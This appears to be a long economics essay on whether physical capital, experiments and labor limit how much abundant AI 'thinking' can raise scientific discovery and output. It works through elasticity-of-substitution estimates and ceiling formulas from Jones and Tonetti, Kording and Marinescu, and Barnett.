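A weak-link model would predict a growing backlog. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, so the backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the backlog grows by twelve a month and the laboratory still tests eight.

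However, the later stages are not all physical. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists placed their bottleneck in experiments or data collection, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering. Some of the others may be short of time for checking. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Checking code or a calculation is cognitive work, so better AI could relieve that part of the bottleneck.

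Researchers can also get more out of each experiment by thinking harder about which hypotheses to test. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year and has 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If it picks at random, it will confirm two on average. With a perfect ranking, it would confirm all ten. If it had 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were true, a perfect ranking would give it 20 discoveries a year, ten times as many as random choice. Better selection couldn't raise that number further, because every experiment would already be succeeding.

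The stamping factory had much less room for improvement, since its presses already ran 60 percent of the time and nine in ten parts were good. A laboratory where most experiments lead nowhere wastes far more of its capacity, so thinking can remove more waste there. No ranking of experiments will be perfect, because scientists need the results to find out which hypotheses are true.

A variant of Kremer's model supports putting a lot of effort into this choice. When production goes through stages and workers can discard bad items along the way, the best workers belong in the later stages, where a mistake ruins more valuable material. Rembrandt left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. In a laboratory, good judgment is most valuable just before somebody spends a year and a colony of mice on an idea, because a bad idea wastes little until then.

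It is unclear whether scientists are choosing better. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though many seemed worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to take on safer projects. That might raise the share of experiments that succeed while lowering the value of each success.

The survey has other limits. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, as Hall points out. It relied on scientists' own impressions and had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused. Discoveries can also increase while the backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that used to have 10 ideas and test 8 might now have 30 ideas and test 12. The survey did not measure how the number or value of discoveries changed, and both are needed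 to estimate how well thinking substitutes for experiments.

### How long one discovery takes

The number of discoveries made each year is a separate question from how long each one takes. When steps have to follow one another, their durations add up. Suppose a new drug takes four years to find and eight years to test in animals and people. Even if AI could find it instantly, the whole process would take eight years instead of twelve, a saving of only a third.

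A drug company could still start many more trials side by side, if it had enough money, staff and patients. The first additional drugs would arrive after eight years, and from then on several times as many could arrive each year. The slow step sets the delay for each drug, while the number of trials companies can run at once sets how many drugs arrive each year. The delay may matter more in forecasts of what AI will achieve by a given year, but the capacity for trials probably matters more over several decades.

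AI could also shorten the tests themselves, for example by finding an early sign in the blood that a drug works, so doctors do not have to wait years for the outcome. Codreanu expects clinical testing and repeating experiments to need people, at least in the short and medium term.

Robots could add capacity, but so far they can do only a limited range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that these are mostly chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Hall reports that drug discovery and experimental biology have not accelerated nearly as much as mathematics has recently.

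### Mathematics needs no laboratory

A mathematician needs almost no physical equipment. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the big news in mid-2025 was AI systems winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By late 2026, AI systems and people who relied heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

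Some mathematical research looks like mass production. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the results are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Chips and electricity are physical inputs, but at these prices they do little to limit mathematics.

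The model failed on about nine in ten problems, but this hardly mattered. A proof is an extreme case of an O-ring product, since one wrong step can make it worthless. If a proof has 100 steps and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole proof has a 37 percent chance of being right. If a computer can find each wrong step and the model can make up to three independent attempts at every step, that chance rises to 99.99 percent.

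Computers can do this kind of checking for proofs written in Lean, a language that lets them verify each step. About 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days of the release, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

When work is easy to check, a large quantity of thinking can make up for uneven quality, which is impossible in Kremer's model. Biologists cannot check their work this easily. To find out whether a protein does what an AI system predicts, somebody has to run an experiment, making the protein in a laboratory and testing it in a living system.

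The contrast between mathematics and biology fits the bottleneck argument well, but laboratory work may not explain the whole difference. AI is also easier to train on mathematics because answers are easy to check, so developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward the correct answers. AI may therefore be better at mathematical thinking than at biological thinking, and biology might lag even if experiments were instant.

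Fields that test their hypotheses by computer simulation could help separate the two explanations because they need no laboratory, although large simulations take a lot of computing power and good data can be scarce. If AI speeds up discovery in these fields about as much as in mathematics, laboratory work is probably what slows biology down. If these fields lag behind mathematics too, despite having enough computing power and data, the quality of AI's thinking becomes a more likely cause.

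Solving more mathematical problems also does not immediately make an economy more productive. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical uses for any of OpenAI's results. One of them is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He has no doubt that some of the ideas would have practical value once mathematicians understood them, and notes that people could also leave it to AI to understand and apply them. Those are cognitive tasks, so they may speed up as well. But if an idea leads to a better battery or a new drug, somebody will still have to build and test it.

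## What do estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor show?

Nobody has directly measured how well thinking substitutes for machines, but economists have spent six decades measuring how well labor as a whole does. The largest survey of their work, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), collects 3,186 estimates of σ between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close enough to 1 that many economists are comfortable using the Cobb–Douglas function. After correcting for three problems, Gechert and colleagues arrive at 0.3.

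The two figures imply very different limits on output when machines are scarce, so it matters where the 0.3 comes from and whether it describes the kind of substitution that abundant cognitive labor would require.

### Reading σ from prices

In principle, σ is easy to measure. Economists find two places or periods in which labor has a different price relative to machines, and compare how many machines firms use per worker. If wages are 10 percent higher in one town and its factories use 5 percent more machinery per worker, σ is about 0.5. With many such comparisons, they can fit a line:

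log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r)

K is capital, L is labor and w is the wage. The rental price of capital, r, is the cost of using a machine for a year, including interest, wear and taxes. The slope of the line is σ.

A firm that maximizes profit hires workers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the wage, and it adds machines until the last one just covers its rental price. The first condition gives a labor equation, which relates output per worker to the wage, and the second gives a capital equation, which relates output per machine to the rental price. In the CES formula, σ is the slope in both equations. Many studies estimate only one of them, while others fit both together with the production function as a system.

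These methods give very different estimates, though they would agree if firms behaved exactly as the formula assumes and the data were perfect. Gechert and colleagues found that estimates from the capital equation averaged 0.5, while those from the labor equation averaged 1.1.

### When workers improve at the same time

The main difficulty in estimating σ is that technology changes along with prices. Suppose that over thirty years wages double relative to the cost of machines, and the number of machines per worker doubles too. A regression would give a σ of 1. But if each worker has also become twice as effective, a given amount of work costs the same relative to machines as it did before, and firms use the same number of machines for it. These data are therefore consistent with every value of σ, including zero.

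Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that economists cannot estimate σ solely from data over time on output, inputs and marginal products. As Oberfield and Raval (2021) explain in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, they also need price changes unrelated to biased technical change, meaning technology changes that make firms want more of one input relative to the other at the same prices.

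Some researchers deal with this problem by assuming how the bias behaves. Ernst Berndt assumed in 1976 that there was no bias and found a σ of about 1 for the United States. Later studies that allowed for a bias found values from 0.5 to 0.9. Other researchers "normalize" the production function by writing every quantity relative to its value at a chosen baseline. In an earlier version of their survey, *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?* (2019), Gechert and colleagues wrote that normalization lets researchers estimate both σ and the bias. It also lowers estimates of σ by about 0.3 on average. But researchers still have to assume something about how the bias grows over time, and Oberfield and Raval point to simulations in which the true σ was hard to recover even under such assumptions.

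### From 0.9 to 0.3

The largest correction is for publication bias. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so a researcher who gets one from noisy data will probably try a different method. The same noise will sometimes produce a σ of 2 when the true value is 0.5, but that estimate looks possible, so it is more likely to be published. Discarding a nonsensical result is reasonable in each case, but doing so repeatedly raises the average of the published estimates.

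This leaves a trace in the data. Without publication bias, imprecise studies would be as likely to come out too low as too high, so their average would match that of precise studies. Gechert and colleagues tested this by fitting a line:

estimate = σ₀ + γ × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. The fitted line has a slope, γ, of about 0.88 and an intercept, σ₀, of about 0.49, so estimates with a standard error of 0.1 average about 0.58, while those with a standard error of 0.5 average about 0.93. The corrected average is σ₀, the value the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. Methods that don't assume a straight line gave corrected averages of 0.43 to 0.55. The number of estimates also jumps suspiciously at the usual threshold for statistical significance, from only 9 just below it to 30 just above.

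Two referees objected to this test. One objection is that some methods might produce both larger estimates and larger standard errors, even if nobody discards any results. Gechert and colleagues responded by using only the part of the standard error that sample size can predict, since sample size probably has little to do with the choice of method. This lowered the corrected average to 0.28, with a wide margin of error (0.04 to 0.47). Another objection is that many studies calculate σ from another coefficient, which can skew the results even without selection. Leaving those studies out gave averages of 0.43 to 0.49.

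The referees also suggested that researchers might compare their results with 1, the Cobb–Douglas value, as well as with zero. Gechert and colleagues found more estimates just high enough to be compatible with 1 than estimates just too low, but this test relied on at most a dozen estimates.

A corrected average of about 0.5 therefore seems fairly solid. Lowering it to 0.3 requires accepting two judgments about which studies are better.

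First, comparisons between industries are more reliable than comparisons between countries. Workers in rich countries tend to be more effective for many reasons, which raises both their output and their wages. In a labor equation, this pulls the estimate toward 1 whatever the true σ is, as in the thirty-year example. Other things equal, estimates from industry data are about 0.2 lower than estimates from country data.

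Second, a good study should use the capital equation. Estimates from the labor equation alone are almost 0.3 higher, other things equal. The capital equation is the better choice if technical progress has mostly made workers more effective, because such progress will have distorted the labor equation much more.

But the capital equation has a weakness too, because it needs a rental price and firms own most of their machines. Researchers usually have to construct that price from interest rates, depreciation, taxes and the prices of new equipment. Random errors in the price flatten the slope, which is σ, and so make σ look smaller than it is. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021), a companion survey by two of the same economists, discusses this kind of error at length. None of the three corrections that lower the estimate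 from 0.9 to 0.3 removes these errors. Studies that use instrumental variables, a technique that can deal with them, do not report systematically different values, which is somewhat reassuring.

Gechert and colleagues also used what they know about how methods affect results to estimate what an ideal study would find. They again got 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. The estimate would be 0.50 if the ideal study used country data, and −0.11 if it measured only short-run responses. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, which suggests that adding and subtracting the average effects of methods is only a rough guide. The survey is strong evidence that σ is below 1, but much weaker evidence that it is 0.3 rather than 0.5.

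### Factories in cheap and expensive towns

Oberfield and Raval avoid the problem of changing technology by comparing factories in the same year. They use census data on more than 180,000 American manufacturing plants, which face different local wages but roughly the same machine prices. If wages are 10 percent higher in one area and σ is 0.4, plants there will use about 4 percent more capital per worker, and their ratio of capital spending to labor spending will be about 6 percent lower. Local wage differences are very persistent, so plants have had time to adjust to them.

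Wages might also be high in some places because the factories there use different technology. To check for this, Oberfield and Raval used wage differences caused by the local climate, among other things. People accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant, and the weather has little to do with how a factory combines workers and machines. The results barely changed, with estimates for individual plants running from about 0.3 to 0.6, compared with about 0.3 to 0.5 for the basic estimates.

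In this method, the slope is σ − 1, so errors in the wage data push the estimate of σ toward 1. In the capital equation, errors in the rental price push the estimate toward zero. Despite these opposite biases, both methods put σ well below 1, which is better evidence than either result alone.

For the whole manufacturing sector, σ is higher than for a single plant. When wages rise, factories that rely mostly on machines gain a cost advantage and take customers from those that rely mostly on workers. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model:

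σ for the sector = (1 − χ) × σ for a plant + χ × ε

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices, and χ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. Within industries, χ averages only about 0.1. If σ is 0.4 for each plant and ε is 2, the sector's σ is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.56. Oberfield and Raval's full calculation, which includes materials and shifts between industries, gives 0.5 to 0.7.

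Other studies of the United States reach similar conclusions. In *U.S. Elasticities of Substitution and Factor Augmentation at the Industry Level*, Young (2013) used data on 35 industries from 1960 to 2005 and concluded that the national σ is probably below 0.62. Gechert and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of US estimates by Knoblach and co-authors as further evidence against a σ of 1.

### It depends on the machine

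The best-known estimate above 1 is about 1.25, from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's 2014 study of why labor's share of income had fallen around the world. They argued that firms had replaced workers with capital goods as those goods became cheaper. This explanation only works if σ is above 1, because cheaper capital raises labor's share when σ is below 1. They estimated σ from differences between countries in how the price of capital changed.

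Their estimate has the usual weakness of comparisons between countries, since the price of capital may have fallen fastest in countries where other factors were also reducing labor's share. Oberfield and Raval find that changes in the prices of labor and capital cannot explain the decline in labor's share in US manufacturing. They attribute it to biased technical change, which on its own would have lowered labor's share by about 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010.

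However, a σ above 1 may be right for some kinds of capital. Aum and Shin, in *Is Software Eating the World*, separate equipment from software in data on Korean firms. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP*, separates information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital in European countries. *The Future of Labor* (2021) uses Chinese automation subsidies, which varied by region and industry, to estimate how easily automation equipment replaces workers. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate an elasticity for AI hardware in the United States.

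| Inputs | σ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and labor, Korea | 0.6 | Aum and Shin |
| Software and labor, Korea | 1.6 | Aum and Shin |
| Traditional capital and labor, Europe | below 1 | Jerbashian |
| Information technology and intellectual property, and labor, Europe | above 1 | Jerbashian |
| Automation equipment and labor, automating firms in China | 3.8 | *The Future of Labor* |
| AI hardware, and skilled labor combined with equipment, US | 0.89 | Luduvice and Pinheiro |
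| Skilled and unskilled labor, US | 0.6–0.9 | Havranek and colleagues |

Computers and software seem to substitute for workers, while ordinary equipment mostly complements them. This could partly reconcile Karabarbounis and Neiman's results with those of their critics, because computing accounts for much of the fall in the price of capital goods. Jerbashian also finds that the elasticity between labor and all capital is still below 1 but has been rising.

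The estimates that bear on physical bottlenecks are those for equipment and traditional capital, which are below 1. A σ of 1.6 between software and labor means that software can readily take over work that people do, but not that it can take over work that presses do, so it isn't evidence against these bottlenecks. The estimate of 3.8 from China also concerns machines replacing people, and it comes from firms that had already chosen to automate, presumably because it was easy for them.

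Luduvice and Pinheiro come closest to measuring AI itself, but they measure it as chips. Their σ of 0.89 describes how well AI hardware substitutes for a bundle of skilled workers and equipment, so it cannot show how well cognitive labor substitutes for equipment. It also comes from a short and unusual period. They estimate that the US stock of AI hardware, adjusted for quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The technology was also changing very quickly, which makes it especially hard to separate substitution from biased technical change.

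The elasticity between skilled and unskilled labor is relevant because skilled work tends to involve more thinking. Economists usually assume a σ of about 1.5, and the 729 published estimates average 1.9. After correcting for publication bias and measurement error, Havranek and colleagues put it at 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States. This suggests that extra cognitive workers are a poor substitute for missing manual workers. But education is a crude measure of who does cognitive work, since many call-center workers without a degree do purely cognitive work.

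### New techniques make substitution easier

A factory whose presses each need one operator can barely substitute between machines and workers this month. Over a few years it can buy different presses, and over a few decades engineers can invent new ways to make the same parts. Each step makes it easier to use more of one input and less of the other.

Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy as a whole can behave as if σ were 1 even when no individual production unit can substitute at all. Charles Jones applied similar reasoning in 2005 to the techniques a firm can choose from.

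A simple case shows why. Suppose every technique needs labor and machines in a fixed ratio and produces a units of output per worker and b units per machine. If a firm employs L workers and K machines in the right ratio, its output is both aL and bK, so the square of its output is ab × KL. Now suppose that techniques involve a trade-off, so that any technique that doubles output per machine halves output per worker, and a × b is always 1. A firm that picks the best technique for its mix of inputs then produces:

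Y = √(K × L)

This is the Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, so the menu of techniques has a σ of 1 even though each technique alone has a σ of 0.

The result depends on which techniques firms can choose from. Houthakker's version requires a particular statistical distribution of productivity across units, and Oberfield and Raval found much less variety among American factories than it would take to bring σ for manufacturing close to 1. However, they only looked at techniques that already existed. When they allow the set of available techniques to change in response to prices, σ lies between their basic estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 and 1. *Persistence of labor share fluctuations and overshooting* (2025) describes a model in which σ differs from 1 in the short run but approaches 1 as firms choose new technology. The model reproduces the way labor's share of US income overshoots after a change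 in productivity, but this is only modest support for a long-run σ of 1, since the model assumes it.

The 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues already refers to the long run, so the low estimates can't be dismissed as short-run numbers. Explicitly short-run estimates are almost 0.4 lower. But in most of these studies, "long run" means that firms have had time to buy different equipment, not that inventors have had time to respond. Factories in high-wage and low-wage towns can all buy the same machines, so comparing them cannot show which machines would exist if wages had changed everywhere. Acemoglu (2025) makes a related point in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*. The standard result that more capital raises wages depends critically on the assumption that accumulating capital does not change which technologies people develop and use.

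A σ of 0.5 or less is therefore reasonable for the next few years. But anyone who expects the bottleneck to last for decades also has to explain why engineers would fail to find techniques that use more thinking and fewer machines.

There may well be such a reason in some industries. In the example above, output grows tenfold when labor grows a hundredfold, but only because the firm switches to a technique that gets ten times as much out of every machine. For a stamping press that already runs most of the time, this would take a radically different part or process. For two centuries wages have risen relative to the cost of machines, so inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labor. They have had much less reason to look for ways to save machines by adding enormous amounts of thought. We can't tell from the historical estimates whether there are many such techniques to find or only a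 few, and AI would make the search much cheaper.

### How far the estimates apply to cheap thinking

All the estimates for capital and labor lump thinking together with manual work, which could make thinking look like a much better substitute for physical inputs than it is. Suppose capital earns 42 percent of income and 64 percent of labor is cognitive, as in the US figures from Jones and Tonetti and from Growiec and colleagues. Suppose also that σ is 1 between machines and manual labor, but only 0.2 between thinking and those two combined. If all wages then rise by 1 percent, firms will use about 0.66 percent more capital per unit of labor. An economist would report a σ of 0.66, well within Oberfield and Raval's range, even though the σ for thinking is only 0.2.

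The error could also go the other way. If machines and manual labor had a σ of only 0.3, a measured value of 0.66 would imply a σ of about 1.1 for thinking. A σ that low for manual labor seems less likely, since machines have long replaced muscle. Still, the usual estimates would leave the elasticity for thinking quite uncertain even if they were perfectly accurate.

The estimates also come from much smaller changes than AI could bring. They rely on towns with somewhat different wages and on decades in which the number of machines per worker rose severalfold, while cheap AI could multiply the amount of thinking per machine by thousands. Using the CES formula to extrapolate that far requires assuming that σ never changes, and there is no strong reason to believe that. *Estimating flexible functional forms using macroeconomic data* concludes that constant elasticities are not appropriate for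 the US economy, and Growiec and Mućk (2015) developed a version of the formula in which σ can vary with the ratio of capital to labor.

Small errors in σ also lead to enormous errors when estimates are extrapolated this far. In the equal-weights example, ten times the thinking raises output 2.1-fold if σ is 0.6 and 2.9-fold if σ is 0.9. With unlimited thinking, the gain is 2.8-fold if σ is 0.6 and about 500-fold if σ is 0.9. The data can therefore support a rough forecast for a tenfold increase in thinking, but they provide very little information about the maximum gain.

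Finally, the estimates are based on human workers, whose time is expensive. No factory pays an engineer to listen to each bearing all day or to replan every delivery each minute, so no data exist on how much machine time this would save. If thinking cost a thousandth as much, firms would find uses for it that have never been worth a salary, much as they kept finding new uses for computers. On the other hand, copies of one AI model have no hands to clear a jammed press, as an engineer could, and they may all overlook something that engineers with different backgrounds might catch.

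## If thinking were free and machines fixed, where would output stop?

The elasticity estimates leave a wide range of values possible. Jones and Tonetti work out what different values would mean for a whole economy by taking an extreme case. They make a fixed set of tasks infinitely productive, leave everything else as it is, and calculate how far output rises.

### The ceiling formula

Divide all the tasks in the economy into cognitive tasks, C, and everything else, N, and combine the two with the CES formula:

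Y = (aN^r + (1−a)C^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ−1)/σ

Suppose cognitive tasks currently have a cost share of s. The other tasks then have a cost share of 1−s, which in a CES economy equals a(N/Y)^r. Now let C grow without limit. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so C^r shrinks to zero and the new level of output, Y′, satisfies (Y′)^r = aN^r. Dividing both sides by Y^r gives:

(Y′/Y)^r = a(N/Y)^r = 1−s

Solving for the ratio of new to old output gives the ceiling:

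Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This takes only two numbers. You don't need to count tasks or know the weight a, because today's cost shares already reflect it.

Labor earns about two thirds of GDP. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third and 1/(1−s) is 1.5. If σ is 0.3, the exponent is 0.43, and unlimited free thinking would raise output by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or 1.19, an increase of only 19 percent. They also work out the case of software, which accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and consider one in which machines do all but 5 percent of tasks.

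| σ | Exponent | Software free (2% of costs) | Cognitive tasks free (33%) | Nearly everything free (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.84 | 89 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

The result for cognitive tasks depends mainly on σ, and plausible differences in s matter less. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett cites an estimate that jobs that can be done entirely from home account for 46 percent of US wages. The hardware–software framework has a higher estimate, with 64 percent of labor being cognitive. If labor earns two thirds of GDP, these figures put s between 0.31 and 0.43. At σ = 0.3, the gain is then between 17 and 27 percent. Keeping s at one third and raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from 19 percent to 238 percent.

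Jones and Tonetti (2026) lowered their value of σ from 0.5 in the slides for a January 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, to 0.3 in their paper two months later. That change alone cuts the gain from 50 percent to 19 percent. They defend the lower value by treating the measured elasticities between capital and labor as an upper limit on σ between tasks.

### What the thinkers do next

The 19 percent figure depends heavily on assuming that nothing else changes. Free cognitive labor would replace people who now earn a third of GDP, and in this calculation they produce nothing afterward.

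Suppose instead that they all take jobs in the remaining tasks. Cognitive labor and other labor each earn a third of GDP, so if wages are equal, the move doubles the labor in those tasks. Capital earns the last third, which means that labor and capital each have half the cost of the remaining tasks. If σ between them is also 0.3, then r is −2.33, and doubling the labor while the machines stay the same raises the output of these tasks by a factor of:

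(0.5 × 2^(−2.33) + 0.5)^(−0.43) = (0.099 + 0.5)^(−0.43) = 1.245

The ceiling is proportional to the output of the remaining tasks, so the two gains multiply:

1.19 × 1.245 = 1.48

The gain rises from 19 to 48 percent. At σ = 0.5, the same change raises the gain from 50 to 100 percent, and at σ = 0.75, output rises 4.7-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

In the first case, twice as many workers produce only a quarter more because they share the same machines. Manual workers may be able to replace machines more easily than this case assumes. If σ between labor and capital in the remaining tasks were 1, while σ between thinking and everything else stayed at 0.3, doubling the labor would raise the output of those tasks by a factor of √2, and the total gain would be 68 percent.

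Accountants can't become electricians overnight, and some never will. Barnett assumes that half of the people whom AI replaces move to other tasks. He starts with 34 percent of work being remote, sets σ at 0.5 as a pessimistic case, and leaves capital out. Free remote work then multiplies output by 1/0.66, or 1.52. The share of the workforce in other tasks grows from 66 to 83 percent, which multiplies output by another 1.26. Even in this case, the two effects together multiply output by 1.9.

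### A physical sector and an intelligence sector

Kording and Marinescu let workers move between sectors from the start. Their model has two sectors and three formulas. In the physical sector, workers and machines produce physical output, with a σ of 0.6 between them. In the intelligence sector, workers and AI do the kind of thinking that people can do remotely, with a σ of 2.2 because AI and people can replace each other fairly easily. The third formula combines the two sectors' output into total output, again with a σ of 0.6. Workers change sectors until they would earn the same in either.

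They measure AI capital as effective computing power, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by how fully it is used and how efficient the algorithms are. Once AI does all the work in the intelligence sector, doubling this capital gives slightly less than twice the sector's output. This slows growth a little but doesn't create a ceiling. The ceiling comes from the σ of 0.6 between the sectors, which makes physical output the limit once thinking is abundant. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu compare this to batting in baseball. A player with an infinitely good brain would still miss balls that are out of reach or too fast for the player's muscles.

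In one simulation, AI takes over every intelligence task within five years, while AI capital doubles every six months and so grows about a thousandfold over the same period. Wages rise quickly, then level off some time after AI has replaced the last workers in the intelligence sector. By the model's formulas, total output is within about 2 percent of its ceiling after five years, so another five years of doubling would add almost nothing.

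If the amount of AI stays fixed during the takeover, wages rise at first because better thinking makes physical work more valuable. They fall later because so many people have moved into the physical sector that each has fewer machines to work with. Doubling the stock of machines raises the peak wage.

The baseline settings, however, imply a surprisingly high ceiling of about 18 times the output of an economy with no automation. The physical sector accounts for only about a quarter of costs at the start, so at σ = 0.6 making thinking free multiplies output by (1/0.25)^1.5, or 8. Physical output also grows 2.3-fold as everybody moves into that sector, and 8 × 2.3 is about 18. But Kording and Marinescu chose the physical sector's weight to illustrate the rise and fall of wages rather than estimating it from data. If we keep their σ but use the cost shares from Jones and Tonetti's example, the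 ceiling drops to 1.84 times if workers stay where they are and about 2.5 times if they move into the physical sector.

Kording and Marinescu take their central value of σ from data on capital and labor in manufacturing, which is also a weak foundation. They reason that capital resembles a physical input and labor resembles an intelligence input, but much factory labor is manual. When they raise σ to 1.33, the ceiling disappears and wages can keep growing for as long as AI does. We can use their model, like those of Growiec and colleagues, to work out what follows if thinking and physical action are complements, but not to determine whether they are.

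### Has extra intelligence paid off less and less?

Kording and Marinescu offer some evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns, part of it about individuals. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. Lewis Terman's long-running study of children with IQs above 140 found that they did reasonably well but were not all hugely successful. Terman's team had also turned away two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low.

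This has little bearing on the claim because it compares people whose abilities differ modestly and whose careers also depend on luck, ambition and family. A laboratory with a thousand times as much thinking but the same equipment is a very different case.

Research productivity is more relevant. The number of researchers has risen for decades, while each one's contribution to economic growth has fallen, including in chips, agriculture and medicine. A shortage of equipment could explain this, but so could a shortage of easy ideas, which is the explanation Kording and Marinescu themselves suggest. The decline is therefore poor evidence of a physical bottleneck. It does suggest that each new way around a bottleneck will take more thinking than the last, though this matters less if thinking is nearly free.

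Information technology, the closest precedent, added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth at its height in the 1990s and 2000s. A shortage of human thought may have limited its contribution. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI could supply that thought, so the history of computers is better evidence that bottlenecks exist than that machines and physical labor are the bottleneck.

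Chatbots have had small effects so far. In a 2024 US survey, workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, which comes to 1.4 percent across all workers. The models were much weaker than today's and workplaces had barely begun to use them, so we can infer little from these figures about what abundant, capable AI would do.

The most direct evidence comes from schools. American school districts that taught online during the COVID-19 pandemic had significantly worse test results than those that kept their classrooms open. The teachers knew as much as before, but they had lost the classroom, the hands-on activities and the ability to manage a class in person. This is good evidence that presence and thinking are not perfect substitutes in teaching. But to estimate σ, we would need to know how much better online teaching would have to be to make up for the loss,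 and the comparison can't show that.

### The pandemic as a test of σ

Barnett uses the same pandemic to argue that σ between remote and in-person work is probably well above 1. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. In his optimistic scenario, σ is 10, and AI that multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 makes the economy more than ten times as large.

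Barnett also relies on a published survey by Havranek and colleagues of 682 estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled labor. After correcting for publication bias, the survey points to a σ of around 4, whereas its 2021 draft put σ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States. The newer figure supports Barnett, but such a large revision shows how uncertain these estimates are. Skill is also only a stand-in for whether people can do a task remotely.

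An accountant who moves from an office to her kitchen table is still doing accounting, so her move shows only that the task never required an office. Barnett considers this possibility but replies that his conclusion would still hold, because AI could then take over a larger share of the economy. A larger share would mean a larger s, but at a low σ that raises the ceiling far less than tenfold. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* adds that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, so we can learn little from them about the tasks that didn't move, and that government spending supported GDP at the time.

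Even if σ is 10 today, large gains are not guaranteed, because σ can fall as thinking becomes more abundant. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* shows this with an economy of accountants and bricklayers. Customers switch very easily between the two, but each firm needs remote and in-person work in nearly fixed proportions. When remote work gets cheaper, spending shifts to the accountants, who use a lot of it, and σ for the whole economy starts at about 10. Once most of the spending has shifted, the accountants' need for some in-person work limits output to about 2.3 times its original level, however much remote work AI supplies. The example is artificial, and other settings in the same model let output grow fiftyfold.

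### Changing the tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never changes. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor that steers by GPS. New methods make these same tasks cheaper. A fixed list keeps the model simple, and Jones and Tonetti point out that adding tasks could easily reduce output, since each would be another potential weak link.

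But real producers also drop tasks. Digital cameras, for example, removed the need to develop film. If cheap cognitive labor helps firms find more tasks they can skip, the ceiling formula will underestimate the gain, because it assumes they still do all the original tasks. Firms can also regroup the remaining steps, as they do in the model by Demirer and colleagues.

People can also replace physical tasks with informational ones. Engineers can crash a simulated car instead of a real one, and doctors can see some patients by video. This raises s in the formula. If redesign shifted a quarter of the remaining costs to cognitive tasks, s would rise from one third to one half. The gain from free thinking would then rise from 19 to 35 percent at σ = 0.3, and from 50 to 100 percent at σ = 0.5.

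Kording and Marinescu accept that such changes could make the physical and intelligence sectors more substitutable over time. They also discuss taxing virtual alternatives to in-person services to protect wages, which would be pointless if those alternatives were always going to be poor.

Better thinking might also replace manual labor by making robots more capable. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti, argues that software is starting to overcome limits in robots' hardware, including their lack of dexterity. It predicts that most weak links after 2030 will be things like energy and will seldom involve human labor. If all labor became free, s would be two thirds, and output would rise by 60 percent at σ = 0.3 or triple at σ = 0.5. But with the stock of machines fixed, software can only improve existing robots, and there are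 far too few of those to do the world's manual work.

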